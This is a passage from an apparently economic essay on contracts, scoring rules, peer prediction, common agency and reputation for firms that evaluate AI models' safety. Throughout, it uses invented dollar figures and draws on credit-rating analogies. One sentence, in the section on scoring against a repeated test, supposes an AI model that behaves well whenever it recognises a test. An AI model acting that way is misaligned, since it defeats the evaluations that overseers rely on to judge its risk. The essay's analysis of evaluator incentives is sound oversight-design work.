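If the agent is risk-neutral and can pay penalties, this costs the principal no more than if it could watch the agent work. That holds even if the agent can quit after seeing its results, provided the principal designs the payments to account for this. In one of Whitmeyer and Zhang's examples, a contract is meant to make an agent investigate until its belief moves from 60 per cent to either 25 or 75 per cent. But the agent does better by investigating less, reporting 75 if its belief rises to about 77 and leaving for other work if it falls to about 52. An evaluator could likewise run weak tests and resign if the results were unclear.

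Risk aversion makes any amount of learning more expensive than the first best, and limited liability may too. In the example of the $600,000 tests, if the evaluator's pay can't fall below zero, the cheapest contract pays $4.27 million if the evaluator reports the high estimate and the harm occurs, $1.07 million if it reports the low estimate and no harm occurs, and nothing otherwise. This contract costs $1.45 million on average, which leaves the evaluator a rent of about $850,000 after the cost of the tests. If the evaluator could earn that much elsewhere, the principal would have to match it anyway, and limited liability would add no cost. This fits Whitmeyer and Zhang's finding that the first best is possible if the agent has good alternatives, can learn cheaply or doesn't have to learn too much.

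With several principals, none of them controls the evaluator's total payment. Even if all of them pay only for accuracy, the evaluator may carry out more expensive tests than any of them wanted if each sets the weight on its scoring rule as though it were the only principal. The principals may also be able to do better than asking for a probability and scoring it. With one principal, theorists can usually consider only contracts that ask the agent to report what it knows about the subject. *Common Agency with Non-Delegation or Imperfect Commitment* (2023) notes that this simplification fails with several principals, because the agent also knows what the others have offered. For example, an insurer might offer a choice of contracts, and the evaluator would choose differently if the developer had promised it a bonus.

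Whitmeyer and Zhang's approach also requires the truth to become known. They call the situation "hopeless" if the principal has no source of information apart from the agent. They do mention contracts that pay according to the principal's decision, such as a bonus for a baseball scout if a recommended player makes the team. Such contracts can't induce every kind of learning, may leave the agent a larger rent, and can distort the principal's decision. For example, a regulator that owed its evaluator a bonus for each blocked model would have a reason to block fewer.

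### Warnings that prevent their own test

Boeken and colleagues give the example of a forecast of rising Covid-19 cases that leads to social distancing, so cases don't rise. Similarly, an evaluator that reports a 65 per cent risk may stop a release, so the harm can't occur. A principal that scored this report in the usual way would fine the evaluator $4.2 million for a warning that may well have been right.

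The principals should therefore ask for the probability of harm if the developer releases the model. Boeken and colleagues show that such conditional forecasts have a well-defined correct answer as long as the forecast affects the outcome only through the decision. That condition fails if a published warning also makes customers use the model more cautiously.

Even a well-defined forecast goes untested if the developer doesn't release the model. As Chen, Kash and colleagues note in *Decision Markets With Good Incentives*, a decision maker can check only the predictions for the action it chose. Paying the evaluator a flat fee when a model is blocked solves part of the problem. With A = 10 and a limit of 20 per cent, an evaluator that believes the risk is exactly 20 per cent expects to earn K − 1.6 if the model is released. If it also earns K − 1.6 when the model is blocked, it will want a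 model blocked exactly when it believes the risk is above the limit. A lower fee would lead it to understate some risks, and a higher one to overstate some. But even the right fee is the same whether the evaluator reports 21 per cent or 99, so the insurer can't use the reported figure, although the regulator still gets the right decision.

When there are several options, the evaluator may steer the decision towards the one whose outcome is most predictable. Hudson (2024), in *Joint Scoring Rules*, recounts an example by Othman and Sandholm that fits a choice between two safeguards. Suppose the first would stop an attack 50 per cent of the time and the second 25 per cent, and the developer picks whichever the evaluator rates higher. An honest evaluator leads the developer to pick the first, and expects a score of −0.69 under the logarithmic rule. If the evaluator claims that the first works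 only 20 per cent of the time, the developer picks the second, whose result is easier to predict, and the expected score improves to −0.56. The false claim is never tested, because the developer doesn't use the first safeguard.

Decision scoring rules prevent this by making the decision partly random. The principal gives every option some chance of being chosen and divides the score by the probability of the option it chose, as *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems* (2022) describes. If a regulator released one in 100 of the models it would otherwise block and multiplied those scores by 100, the evaluator's expected score would no longer depend on the decision. But no regulator could justify releasing a model with a 65 per cent chance of catastrophe just to keep its evaluator honest. The evaluator couldn't afford the possible loss either. With A = 10,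 it would lose $422 million if it reported 65 per cent and the model turned out to be harmless. The method is more plausible for small trials in which any harm would be limited.

Another approach, which Hudson attributes to Oesterheld and Conitzer, is to let the expert choose the action and pay it a share of the resulting benefit. With several principals, whether this works depends on the share each one gives. In the earlier example, releasing a dangerous model gains the developer $5 million after its own losses and costs the insurer $23 million. If both give the evaluator 1 per cent of their gains and losses, it loses $180,000 by clearing such a model. If the developer gives 5 per cent and the insurer still gives 1 per cent, the evaluator gains $20,000 by clearing a model that it knows is dangerous.

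Hudson's solution is to hire at least two experts and pay each according to how much more accurate it is than the others. An expert then gains nothing by steering the decision towards a predictable option, because that raises the other experts' scores too. Hudson proves that the principal can then identify and take its preferred action, if it follows a suitable decision rule and all the experts know the true probabilities. The last assumption is strong, because rival evaluation firms will often have run different tests. The payments also give the experts only a weak incentive to report honestly on the options that the principal rejects.

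A principal may not have asked about the right outcomes. *Decision-Relevant Predictions* (2026) describes a firm deciding whether to replace an old software system. The firm may choose wrongly if its forecast categories group minor failures with major ones, and it never sees how the rejected option would have performed. Using a single category of "serious harm" carries the same risk.

### Scoring against a repeated test

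If the truth is unavailable or decades away, the principals can score the report against an independent repeat of the tests. Xia (2025), in *Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States*, proves that one principal can induce any feasible learning however noisy the check is, as long as repeating it indefinitely would reveal how often each state occurs. But the noisier the check, the more the principal has to pay.

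The quadratic rule shows why. Suppose the repeat flags 70 per cent of dangerous models and 30 per cent of safe ones. Count a flag as 1.75 and a pass as −0.75. For a dangerous model, the average is 0.7 × 1.75 − 0.3 × 0.75 = 1, and for a safe model it is zero, so this number, call it z, is right on average. A principal can then pay

K − Ar² + 2Arz,

and an evaluator that believes p again does best to report p. With A = 10 and a report of 0.65, though, the evaluator's pay now swings by $32.5 million depending on the check, compared with $13 million if the truth were known. The swing is inversely proportional to the difference between the two flag rates. If that difference were 2 percentage points instead of 40, it would be 20 times as large again. If there were no difference, the check would be worthless.

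Several principals can each use a separate check, and their combined payments will still reward honest reporting if each check is right on average. To ensure this, the principals have to know the checks' error rates. If a check catches only 50 per cent of dangerous models but the principals assume it catches 70 per cent, an evaluator that believes a model has a 0.25 probability of being dangerous does best to report 0.125.

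Xia also compares checks. Suppose one check is right 70 per cent of the time about both safe and dangerous models, and another catches 80 per cent of dangerous models but also flags half of the safe ones. Neither is more informative for every purpose, but motivating an expert always costs less with the first. Insurers that want good evaluators should therefore not choose a check only for how many dangerous models it catches.

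The principals don't have to check every result. *Incentivizing Evaluation via Limited Access to Ground Truth* (Gao, Wright and Leyton-Brown, 2016) analyses random spot checks in which the evaluator earns a fixed amount for unchecked work. If careful work costs the evaluator $2,000 more per result and raises its expected reward for a checked result by $20,000, checking just over one result in ten is enough to make careful work worthwhile.

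Common blind spots are a more serious problem. Xia assumes that the agent can learn about the check's errors only by learning about the truth. But an evaluator that knows how the repeat team works can predict what that team will find. If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test, both teams will see good behaviour, and the evaluator will earn the most by reporting a low risk even if it suspects the risk is higher.

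### Scoring against other evaluators

Peer prediction pays participants according to how their reports relate to one another, without checking them against the truth. *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (Qiu, Carroll and Allen, 2026) applies it to language models. A separate model, called the expert, estimates the probability of one participant's answer before and after receiving a second participant's answer. The second participant's score is the increase in the logarithm of that probability. An informative answer helps the expert predict the other answers, so it tends to score well.

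Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers form an equilibrium if everyone starts from the same beliefs, and that no other equilibrium gives any participant a higher payoff. If starting beliefs differ, honesty is still approximately an equilibrium in large and varied groups. In their experiments, malicious training first made a model with 8 billion parameters less truthful. Training it on these scores then restored most of the lost truthfulness, even though the expert had only 0.135 billion parameters.

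Evaluation firms, however, have to pay for their information, and they can see cheap information that is no use to the principals. Suppose two evaluators each receive $1 million if they agree on whether a model is dangerous. If each runs a $300,000 test that is right 90 per cent of the time, they agree 82 per cent of the time and keep an average of $520,000 each. If both copy the risk rating in the developer's documentation, they always agree and each keeps $1 million.

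More sophisticated schemes pay nothing for agreement that was predictable from the evaluators' other reports, which removes the reward for calling every model safe. But the developers' ratings vary from model to model, so evaluators can still earn money by copying them. Gao and colleagues prove that for every scheme that relies only on the agents' reports and doesn't require knowledge of how their information is distributed, there are settings in which all the agents prefer to report the information that takes little effort to obtain. Earlier guarantees that honest reporting earns the most assumed that each agent had only one piece of information about each item, and the theorem by Qiu and colleagues makes a similar assumption.

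For all the general-purpose schemes that Gao and colleagues examined, combining peer prediction with spot checks requires at least as many checks as using spot checks alone. Peer payments reward an agent for doing what the others do, so if the others are careless, the checks must also outweigh the reward for matching them. *Spot Check Equivalence* (2024) also treats the availability of low-effort information as a potentially strong objection to peer prediction. It describes a proposal by Kong and Schoenebeck for cases in which agents who work hard can see everything that lazier agents see. AI evaluation may be one of these cases, since a careful evaluator can read the developer's documentation.

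A principal who pays for low numbers makes matters much worse. *Buying Private Data without Verification* (2014) points out that peer prediction models assume agents care only about the scheme's payments, not about how anyone uses their reports. Suppose two evaluators both believe 0.25, and each loses 10 times the squared difference between their reports. If a developer also pays each of them for a lower number, with b = 2, each wants to report 0.10 less than the other. They undercut each other until both report zero. The same happens if b is only 0.02. It also happens if the developer pays only one of them, because the other still wants to match that evaluator's report.

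Scoring the reports partly against the truth prevents this collapse only if that part has enough weight. If both evaluators face the same payments, their reports settle at p − b/(2A), where A is now only the weight on the truth. With b = 2 and a weight of 10 on the truth, they report 0.15. With a weight of 1 on the truth and 9 on agreement, they report zero.

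## Separate contracts and separate reports

Much of the common-agency literature concerns "truthful equilibria". The term describes the offers that principals make to the agent. It doesn't imply that the agent reports truthfully to them, as a buyer of evaluations would want.

### Truthful offers and false reports

The term comes from Bernheim and Whinston's *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence* (1986), published the same year as their paper on hidden effort. In a menu auction, everyone can see what the agent does. Each principal lists what it will pay for each possible action, and the agent takes the action that leaves it best off. The principals might be contractors bidding for parts of a government project, or interest groups trying to influence an official.

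A principal's offer is truthful if the differences between its payments match the differences in what the actions are worth to it. If the principal values one action $2 million more than another, it offers $2 million more for that action, so it keeps the same net gain whichever action the agent takes. The exception is an action worth less to the principal than that gain, for which it offers nothing.

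In Bernheim and Whinston's example, two bidders want an object that the seller can divide into two pieces.

| | Worth to A | Worth to B | A's truthful offer | B's truthful offer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First piece | 6 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Second piece | 5 | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| Whole object | 8 | 7 | 3 | 3 |

The seller earns 3 by giving the first piece to A and the second to B. This is also the most valuable division, worth 12 in total. Truthful offers always lead to an efficient action, because if the agent were about to choose an action with a lower total value, it would earn more by choosing the most valuable one.

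Other equilibria can be inefficient. Suppose both bidders offer 7 for the whole object and nothing for either piece. Neither can gain by bidding for one piece, since nobody is bidding for the other. A gets the whole object, which is worth only 8. Bernheim and Whinston give two reasons to expect truthful equilibria instead. A bidder always has a truthful offer among its best responses, and truthful equilibria survive even when groups of bidders can talk and agree on new offers that none of them would then want to abandon.

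Now suppose the visible action is an evaluator's report, and the evaluator knows that a model is dangerous. Releasing the model would still gain the developer $5 million, and would cost the insurer only $3 million because of a limit in the policy. In the truthful equilibrium, the developer offers $3 million for clearance and the insurer offers $3 million for a warning. The evaluator clears the model, so the report is false even though both offers are truthful. If the insurer stood to lose $23 million, it would pay $5 million and get a warning, but it would also get one about a safe model if it stood to lose the same amount from that model's release.

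In this example, the evaluator earns $3 million for a report that costs it nothing to write. If both principals had wanted the model cleared, the evaluator would have earned nothing. Bernheim and Whinston find that the agent's pay generally rises with the conflict between the principals, so an evaluator that sells its conclusions profits from its clients' disagreements.

People do not reliably reach truthful equilibria either. In *Common Agency and Computational Complexity*, Kirchsteiger and Prat (1999) compared truthful equilibria with what they call natural equilibria, in which each principal offers money for at most one action. The bidders who bid only for the whole object are an example. Natural equilibria are much easier to compute. In a laboratory game where the two kinds of equilibrium predicted different choices, the agent made the choice predicted by the natural equilibrium in 65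 per cent of matches and the choice predicted by the truthful one in less than 5 per cent.

This was a single game, and results elsewhere are more encouraging. In *Games played through agents in the laboratory* (Ensthaler, Huck and Leutgeb, 2020), people acted as principals and made offers to several computerised agents, and the efficient outcome was common. But the natural equilibrium suggests a plausible problem for an evaluator's clients. If the developer pays only for full clearance and the insurer only for a full warning, nobody pays for a recommendation of limited release, even if that would be best for them jointly.

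### The revelation principle and why it fails

When there is only one principal, theorists can greatly simplify the search for a good contract. Suppose an insurer doesn't know whether an evaluator's tests are cheap or expensive to run. It could settle the contract by any procedure, such as several rounds of bidding, and each kind of evaluator would end up with some contract. The insurer could instead ask the evaluator which kind it is and promise it the contract that kind would have ended up with. By lying, the evaluator could only get a contract that it could have had under the original procedure and did not want, so honesty is its best choice.

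Under the revelation principle, any result that one principal can achieve with some contract, it can also achieve with a contract under which the agent does best by reporting its private information honestly. The principal may have to pay an evaluator with cheap tests a rent, meaning more than its costs, to get it to report that the tests are cheap.

The principle can fail with several principals, because the agent also knows the others' offers. Suppose, as before, that the evaluator's thorough tests cost $100,000 more than quick ones and raise the chance of a confirmed result from 50 to 90 per cent. The insurer offers it a choice between a flat $50,000 and a bonus of $80,000 for a confirmed result. If the developer pays $300,000 more for a confirmed result than for a missed flaw, the evaluator tests thoroughly and chooses the bonus, which is worth $72,000 on average. If the developer pays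 a flat fee, the evaluator runs the quick tests and chooses the flat $50,000, because the bonus would be worth only $40,000 on average.

The evaluator has the same costs and abilities in both cases, so the insurer could not tell the cases apart by asking the evaluator only about those. The evaluator's choice from the insurer's menu does differ between the cases, so the insurer learns something about the developer's contract without seeing it.

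Principals can also use such a menu to deter one another. *The Revelation and Delegation Principles in Common Agency Games* (Martimort and Stole, 2001) gives an example in which the agent has no private information about itself and each principal controls one decision. Each cell below lists the payoffs of principal 1, principal 2 and the agent, in that order.

| | Principal 2 chooses A | Principal 2 chooses B | Principal 2 chooses C |
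|---|---|---|---|
| Principal 1 chooses A | 1, 1, 1 | 2, 0, 2 | −1, 5, 10 |
| Principal 1 chooses B | 0, 2, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Principal 1 chooses C | 5, −1, 10 | 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0, 0 |

If each principal has to make a single fixed choice, the only equilibrium is for both to choose C, and everyone gets zero. The principals would both prefer B, but if one chooses B, the other gains by switching to A.

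Now suppose each principal lets the agent choose between B and C. The agent chooses B from both, and everyone gets 1. If principal 1 offers A instead, the agent responds by choosing C from principal 2, which raises the agent's payoff from 2 to 10 and leaves principal 1 with −1. The threat of C therefore keeps both principals from offering A, although the agent never chooses C in equilibrium. If the contracts offered only B, this threat would disappear and the equilibrium would break down.

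Han and Leal (2024) point out in *Competing Mechanisms in Games Played Through Agents* that price-matching clauses work in a similar way. A shop that promises to match its rivals' lower prices relies on customers to report them. The rivals know that the shop will respond at once if they cut prices, so the clause can keep prices high.

Martimort and Stole mention a more worrying way the principle fails. One principal may want the agent to lie to another, and then there may be no equilibrium in which the agent reports honestly to everyone.

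*Common Agency games with separable preferences* (Attar, Majumdar and colleagues, 2003) shows that the principle still holds with several principals if the agent's ranking of one principal's offers never depends on the other principals' offers or on the agent's own hidden action. An evaluator will often violate this condition. In the insurer's menu above, the evaluator prefers the bonus when it tests thoroughly and the flat fee when it doesn't, and the developer's contract determines which test it runs.

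### Menus and reports about other contracts

One way to repair the revelation principle is to have the agent describe both itself and the other principals' contracts. But the developer's contract may depend on what the evaluator says about the insurer's contract, which may depend on what the evaluator says about the developer's, and so on. Larry Epstein and Michael Peters proved in 1999 that there is a language rich enough to describe all this, but it is too complicated for most applications.

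Peters, and separately Martimort and Stole, found a simpler solution, known as the menu theorem. Whatever procedures the principals use, they can reach the same equilibrium outcome if each offers a menu of contracts and lets the agent choose. This works because a procedure only turns the agent's messages into a contract. A principal can instead list every contract that some message would produce, and the agent can pick the one its preferred message would have produced.

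The theorem matters for the hidden-effort results because they assume that each principal offers a single payment schedule. Pavan and Calzolari (2010) explain that single offers are enough under a condition that often holds when principals pay money for visible actions, but typically fails when each principal chooses an incentive scheme for hidden effort. Clients that each offered an evaluator a menu of payment schedules might therefore reach outcomes that Bernheim and Whinston's hidden-effort model leaves out.

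The menu theorem doesn't show which menus the principals will offer or what the agent will choose from them. To make this easier to work out, Pavan and Calzolari have the agent report to each principal both its private information and the contracts it is choosing from the other principals. They call an equilibrium truthful if the agent reports all this honestly whenever at most one principal has departed from its expected offer. This is closer to the everyday meaning of "truthful" than Bernheim and Whinston's usage, but it still concerns what the agent says about itself and its contracts, so an evaluator could report every contract honestly and still lie about a model.

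In their example, two domestic firms lobby a policy-maker who must choose between protection and free trade, and each firm offers to compete more or less aggressively under each policy. If the firms can make only single offers, the best equilibrium for them is protection with aggressive competition, in which each firm gets −0.5 and the policy-maker gets 2. Under Pavan and Calzolari's scheme, the second firm promises to compete less aggressively under protection as long as the policy-maker reports that the first is doing the same. The firms then get 0.5 and −0.5, and the policy-maker's payoff falls to 1. Since that payoff reflects consumers' welfare as well as profits, the firms have used the policy-maker's honest reports to collude at consumers' expense.

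The scheme covers equilibria in which nobody randomises and the agent's choice from one principal depends only on its private information and the contracts it chooses from the others. Pavan and Calzolari extend it to other cases by having the agent report more, such as the name of any principal that has departed from its expected offer.

*Decomposing Common Agency* (Feng, 2026) analyzes the principals one at a time. For each contract that one principal might offer, it calculates the most the agent could gain by combining that contract with the agent's best choice from the other principals' menus. This calculation includes everything the principal needs to know about its rivals, so the principal can design its menu as if it were the agent's only principal. The menus must still be consistent with one another, because each principal's calculation depends on the others' menus.

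The solutions may also be incompatible when the agent is indifferent. Suppose an evaluator is equally happy with two combinations of contracts. The insurer's menu is worth offering only if the evaluator picks the first, and the developer's only if it picks the second. Each menu is the best response to the other if the evaluator picks the combination that menu relies on, but no choice by the evaluator supports both. Feng gives a condition that rules out such conflicts. It holds automatically if the agent is never indifferent between combinations, or if all but one of the principals offer a single contract each.

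Feng's method leaves out equilibria that depend on strategic shields, the paper's term for options that nobody chooses. Option C in Martimort and Stole's example is one. The method works best when each principal cares only about its own dealings with the agent. When principals also care about each other's outcomes, it needs strong assumptions about how the agent would choose from menus that nobody offers in equilibrium. This harder case includes an insurer and a developer that both depend on the same evaluation.

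### Do agents report honestly on other principals' offers?

Han and Leal tested in the laboratory whether agents tell one principal the truth about another. In their theory, several agents each tell every principal whether another principal has departed from its expected offer. If a majority report a departure, the principal receiving the reports switches to payments that punish the offender. An insurer could similarly ask two evaluation firms whether the developer had offered them a bonus for clearance.

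The agents may prefer the punishment payments and agree to report a departure that never happened. To discourage this, the principal pays nothing if the reports differ. The experiment had two agents in each group. Both told the truth in 67.3 per cent of cases, and 29.4 per cent of agents never lied. But the estimated chance that both would lie rose from about 9 per cent at the start to just under 20 per cent at the end, and to nearly 40 per cent in many groups. Agents were more likely to lie together when they had more to gain.

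Agents in groups that managed to lie together at least once earned about 8 per cent less than those in groups that never did, probably because failed attempts left them with nothing. Still, the rising trend suggests that an insurer should be wary of asking the same two firms year after year.

### One public report or several private ones

An evaluator also decides what to tell each party about the model itself. It might assure the developer that a flaw is minor but warn the regulator that it is serious. *Cheap Talk with Two Audiences* (Farrell and Gibbons, 1989) examines when a speaker is more honest with two audiences at once than with either alone. Cheap talk means claims that are free to make and that nobody can verify, so the speaker is never penalized for being wrong, unlike an evaluator under a scoring rule.

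In their model, the speaker knows which of two situations is true, and each listener wants to act on the truth. Here the speaker is the evaluator, who knows whether an AI model has a serious flaw, and the listeners are the report's readers. Each reader has two numbers, one for each situation, which measure how much more the evaluator gains if that reader believes the truth than if the reader believes the opposite. A negative number means that the evaluator would rather deceive that reader. A private report is credible only if neither of that reader's numbers is negative. A public report tells both readers the same thing, so it is credible only if the two readers' numbers add up to zero or more in each situation.

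The figures below are invented and are in thousands of dollars. The second reader is a group of customers in the first two rows and a regulator in the third.

| | Developer: flaw / no flaw | Second reader: flaw / no flaw | Public report: flaw / no flaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-sided discipline | 30 / 30 | −10 / 20 | 20 / 50 |
| Subversion | 30 / 30 | −40 / 20 | −10 / 50 |
| Mutual discipline | −20 / 30 | 40 / −10 | 20 / 20 |

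In the first row, the developer wants accurate warnings and rewards the evaluator for them, but the evaluator loses a little business if customers hear about a flaw. In a private report to customers, the evaluator would always claim that the model had no flaw, so they would ignore the report. In a public report, the same lie would gain the evaluator $10,000 with the customers but cost it $30,000 with the developer. The evaluator therefore tells the truth, and the customers can believe the report.

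In the second row, customers' reactions hurt the evaluator more than the developer's gratitude helps it. If the report were public, the evaluator would deny any flaw, and nobody would learn anything from it, not even the developer, whom the evaluator would have warned honestly in private. Farrell and Gibbons suggest that letters of recommendation work this way, since a referee may be less candid if the candidate will read the letter.

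In the third row, the evaluator wants the developer to think well of the model and the regulator to think the evaluator is vigilant. In private, it would always tell the developer that there was no flaw and the regulator that there was one, so neither could trust its report. In a public report, either lie would hurt the evaluator more with one reader than it would help with the other, so it does better to tell the truth. Similarly, a firm that wants to look profitable to credit-rating agencies but poor to its trade union may be believable only when it speaks to both at once.

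Farrell and Gibbons prove that when there are only two possible situations, a public report is credible if private reports to both readers are credible. McLean (2008), in *A Cheap Talk Game with Multiple Audiences*, allows three situations and finds cases where private reports convey information but no public statement is credible. Evaluators often grade risks on more than two levels, so an evaluator that has to report publicly could be unable to say anything credible, even if it could give each reader useful information in private.

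*Cheap Talk with Multiple Audiences*, an experimental paper by Battaglini and Makarov, found that speakers conveyed more information in games where the theory allows honest talk than in games where it doesn't. Adding a second audience also changed what speakers told the first.

### Confidential findings and publication rights

The case for confidentiality is strongest in the second row of the table, where the developer gets an honest warning only if customers never see it. Customers may still benefit, because the developer can repair the flaw. If it releases the model without repairing the flaw, customers face a danger they don't know about.

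Delayed publication might preserve some of the benefit of both. Suppose customers hear about a flaw only after the developer has repaired it, and their reaction then costs the evaluator $20,000 instead of $40,000. The evaluator's total for reporting a flaw rises from −$10,000 to $10,000, so it can be honest in a report that everyone eventually reads. The delay would not help if customers reacted just as badly to repaired flaws as to unrepaired ones.

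Penalties for inaccuracy can also make the evaluator report truthfully, and they can be much smaller for a public report than for private ones. If the evaluator expected to lose more than $10,000 whenever it hid a flaw, it would tell the truth in a public report. For a private report to customers, the expected penalty would have to exceed $40,000, because the evaluator would no longer risk losing the developer's goodwill by lying.

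In the third row, the best rule is to give the developer and the regulator the same report, but the evaluator might prefer to stay silent. Suppose that without any news, the developer would treat the model as sound and the regulator would treat it as flawed. If there is a flaw, the evaluator gains $40,000 by staying silent, because only the regulator then acts on the truth, and $20,000 by making an honest public report. If there is no flaw, it gains $30,000 by staying silent and $20,000 by reporting. Farrell and Gibbons describe a boss with two candidates for one promotion, both of whom will stay as long as they have some hope of getting it. The boss would rather say nothing than tell one of them the truth and lose that employee.

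A right to publish may therefore do little if the evaluator doesn't want to use it. A duty to publish is stronger, but the evaluator could comply with a vague statement that changes neither reader's beliefs. To prevent that, the duty would have to cover evidence that readers can check, such as the tests and their results, so that the report is no longer cheap talk.

In Farrell and Gibbons's model, if both readers would act the same way without new information, the evaluator never prefers silence to an honest public report. Farrell and Gibbons expect the evaluator to make such a report whenever it would be credible, because the evaluator can point out that it would have no reason to make the same claim if the claim were false.

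The developer may instead control publication. Suppose the evaluator reports honestly to the developer in private, and the developer publishes only the reports it likes. Customers can treat a missing report as a bad sign only if they know that an evaluation took place. A contract that lets the developer withhold the findings would therefore serve customers better if it at least let the evaluator announce that it had been hired and had finished its work.

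## Repeat business and competition between evaluators

Developers release new models every few months and need each one evaluated. An evaluator writing about one model therefore also has to think about who will test the next. If the developer chooses the evaluator, even one paid a flat fee can gain from a favourable report, because it may be hired again.

### How a flat fee rewards leniency

Suppose a developer pays its evaluator the same fee whatever the report says. Let V be the future profit the evaluator would earn if the developer kept hiring it, and let d be the amount by which a harsh report lowers the probability of being rehired. A harsh report then costs the evaluator dV in expected future profit. This gives the evaluator the same incentive as a bonus of dV for clearing the model, even if the developer never promised one.

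Who paid the fixed fee made no difference in Bernheim and Whinston's one-round model, but it matters a great deal with repeat business, because the party that pays this year's fee can refuse to pay next year's.

The evaluator has to weigh this bonus against what it would lose if a false clearance came to light. Call the chance of that q, the penalty F and the lost profit from other clients R. A false clearance pays if

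dV > q(F + R).

Suppose an evaluator's tests show that a model is dangerous. Keeping the developer as a client is worth $2 million in future profit, and the chance of keeping it is 90 per cent after a clearance and 60 per cent after a warning. The implicit bonus for a clearance is therefore 0.3 × $2 million = $600,000. The evaluator has two other clients of the same size, so R is $4 million, and the penalty is $1 million. If a false clearance has a 5 per cent chance of coming to light, its expected cost is 0.05 × ($4 million + $1 million) = $250,000, which is less than the bonus, so the evaluator profits on average by lying.

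The evaluator would do better to be honest if the chance of discovery were above 12 per cent. It would also be honest if it had six other clients instead of two, because it would then expect to lose $650,000 by reporting falsely. But the White House accord has only six signatories, so few auditors are likely to have that many clients of this size.

Higher fees don't solve the problem. If the profit from every client doubled, the bonus would rise to $1.2 million and the expected loss to only $450,000. Extra profit helps if it comes from someone who would stay after a harsh report and leave only after a proven false one. In the original case, an insurer that gave the evaluator other work worth $10 million in profit on those terms would raise the expected loss to $750,000, more than the bonus.

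An implicit bonus distorts reported probabilities just as a written one does. In the earlier example of a 20 per cent release limit, a $100,000 bonus led the evaluator to report 20 per cent for any belief between 20 and 30 per cent. A $600,000 bonus would raise the top of that range to about 44 per cent.

### One open principal and one hidden one

The economist Jean Tirole analysed a more direct form of this problem in 1986. In his model, an owner hires a supervisor to watch a worker, and the supervisor sometimes finds proof of how productive the worker is. The supervisor can hide this proof but can't forge it, and the worker can secretly pay the supervisor to hide it.

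In an AI evaluation, the regulator is the owner, the evaluator is the supervisor and the developer is the worker. The evaluator then has two principals, the regulator, whose offer is public, and the developer, whose offer is secret. Unlike Bernheim and Whinston's principals, the developer can wait until the evaluator has found something and then pay only for silence about that finding.

The regulator can prevent the bribe by paying at least as much for the proof as the developer would pay to hide it. In the earlier example, the developer gained $5 million, after its own losses, from releasing a dangerous model, so the regulator would have to offer $5 million for proof of danger. Tirole shows more generally that the owner can always do as well with a contract that leaves no room for a bribe as with one that tolerates bribery. But preventing bribes this way is expensive, so the owner also has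 a reason to reduce what the worker gains from a cover-up. If a fine cut the developer's gain to $2 million, a reward of $2 million would be enough.

The reward also depends on how the developer can pay the evaluator. If it can only renew the contract, it can offer no more than the $600,000 that renewal is worth to the evaluator, and the regulator can match that at a much lower cost. A ban on side jobs and consultancy work would therefore reduce the cost of securing honest reports, even if the developer still chose its evaluator.

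A developer can also pay the evaluator before it has found anything. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cover payments that persuade the supervisor to stop monitoring. Suppose again that testing costs $1 million, a fifth of models are dangerous, and the regulator pays $5 million for proof. The evaluator only breaks even on average by testing, so it would accept almost any payment not to test. A developer paying in cash would offer up to $1 million, because that is what it gains on average if its model goes untested. The regulator would have to raise the reward to $10 million to outbid this offer.

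If tests cost only $100,000, a reward of $5.5 million would be enough, which is barely more than the reward needed to prevent bribes after the fact. This fits Bac and Kucuksenel's finding that the owner can ignore early collusion when supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. But frontier evaluations are rarely cheap, and the early payment need not look like a bribe, since a developer could hire whichever evaluator proposed the narrowest tests.

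### Shopping for a rating

The developer's threat to leave is credible only if another evaluator will take the job. Credit rating agencies have worked under this threat for decades. They grade how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the grade. In *The Credit Ratings Game*, Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010) model what happens when an issuer (a company that sells an investment) can choose which ratings to publish.

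In their model, an investment is equally likely to be good or bad. Only bad investments can default, though they don't always. The agency sets a fee, receives an imperfect private signal about the investment and proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it publishes the rating. It never publishes an unfavourable one, because that would put investors off, so the agency is paid only if the rating is favourable.

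Reputation keeps the agency honest. If it gives a good rating despite a bad signal and the investment defaults, investors ignore its ratings from then on. It tells the truth only if its fee is smaller than the future profit it expects to lose by lying. For example, suppose the signal is right 80 per cent of the time and bad investments default half the time. A good rating given despite a bad signal is then followed by a default 40 per cent of the time. If the agency has $5 million in future profit to lose, it is honest as long as its fee is below $2 million.

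This example assumes conditions in which reputation works well. Bolton and colleagues assume that investors can tell after a default whether the agency lied or made an honest mistake, an assumption they call "somewhat extreme". After an AI accident, outsiders may also find it hard to tell whether the evaluator hid a flaw or missed it.

The fee depends on how many investors are trusting, meaning that they take ratings at face value. Sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives and pay nothing extra for a rating that every issuer can get. When more investors are trusting, a good rating is worth more to the issuer, so the agency can charge more and has more to gain from inflating it. Bolton and colleagues therefore expect the most inflation in booms, when investors are less careful and few defaults expose false ratings. They also expect it for large issuers and those that return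 often. In a sample of American deals in securities backed by subprime mortgages, 12 firms accounted for 80 per cent of the business.

A second agency has mixed effects on honesty. A second good rating adds less value than the first, so each agency charges less and is less tempted to lie, but each also has less future profit to lose. The larger problem is that the issuer can hide a bad rating even if both agencies are honest. If each agency's signal is right 80 per cent of the time, a single honest agency approves 20 per cent of bad investments. With two honest agencies, 36 per cent get at least one good rating, and with five, 67 per cent do. Sophisticated investors can draw conclusions from a missing rating, but trusting investors don't.

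Because of this shopping, two agencies are less efficient than one for a wide range of values in the model. In a two-period version, where the value of reputation comes from the agencies' own future profits, one agency is always better.

Bolton and colleagues find that paying a rating agency in advance, whatever the rating, removes its reason to inflate. Issuers could still shop for the best rating, so Bolton and colleagues would also require them to disclose every rating they request. They also warn that agencies with guaranteed fees might put less work into accuracy. Advance payment is less effective for an evaluator with regular clients, because it secures the fee for one report but leaves the next contract at risk.

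### A third rating agency

Moody's and Standard & Poor's (S&P) dominated American credit ratings until a third agency, Fitch, expanded in the late 1990s. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007. Fitch grew much faster in some industries than in others, and *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) uses this variation to study how Moody's and S&P responded between 1995 and 2006.

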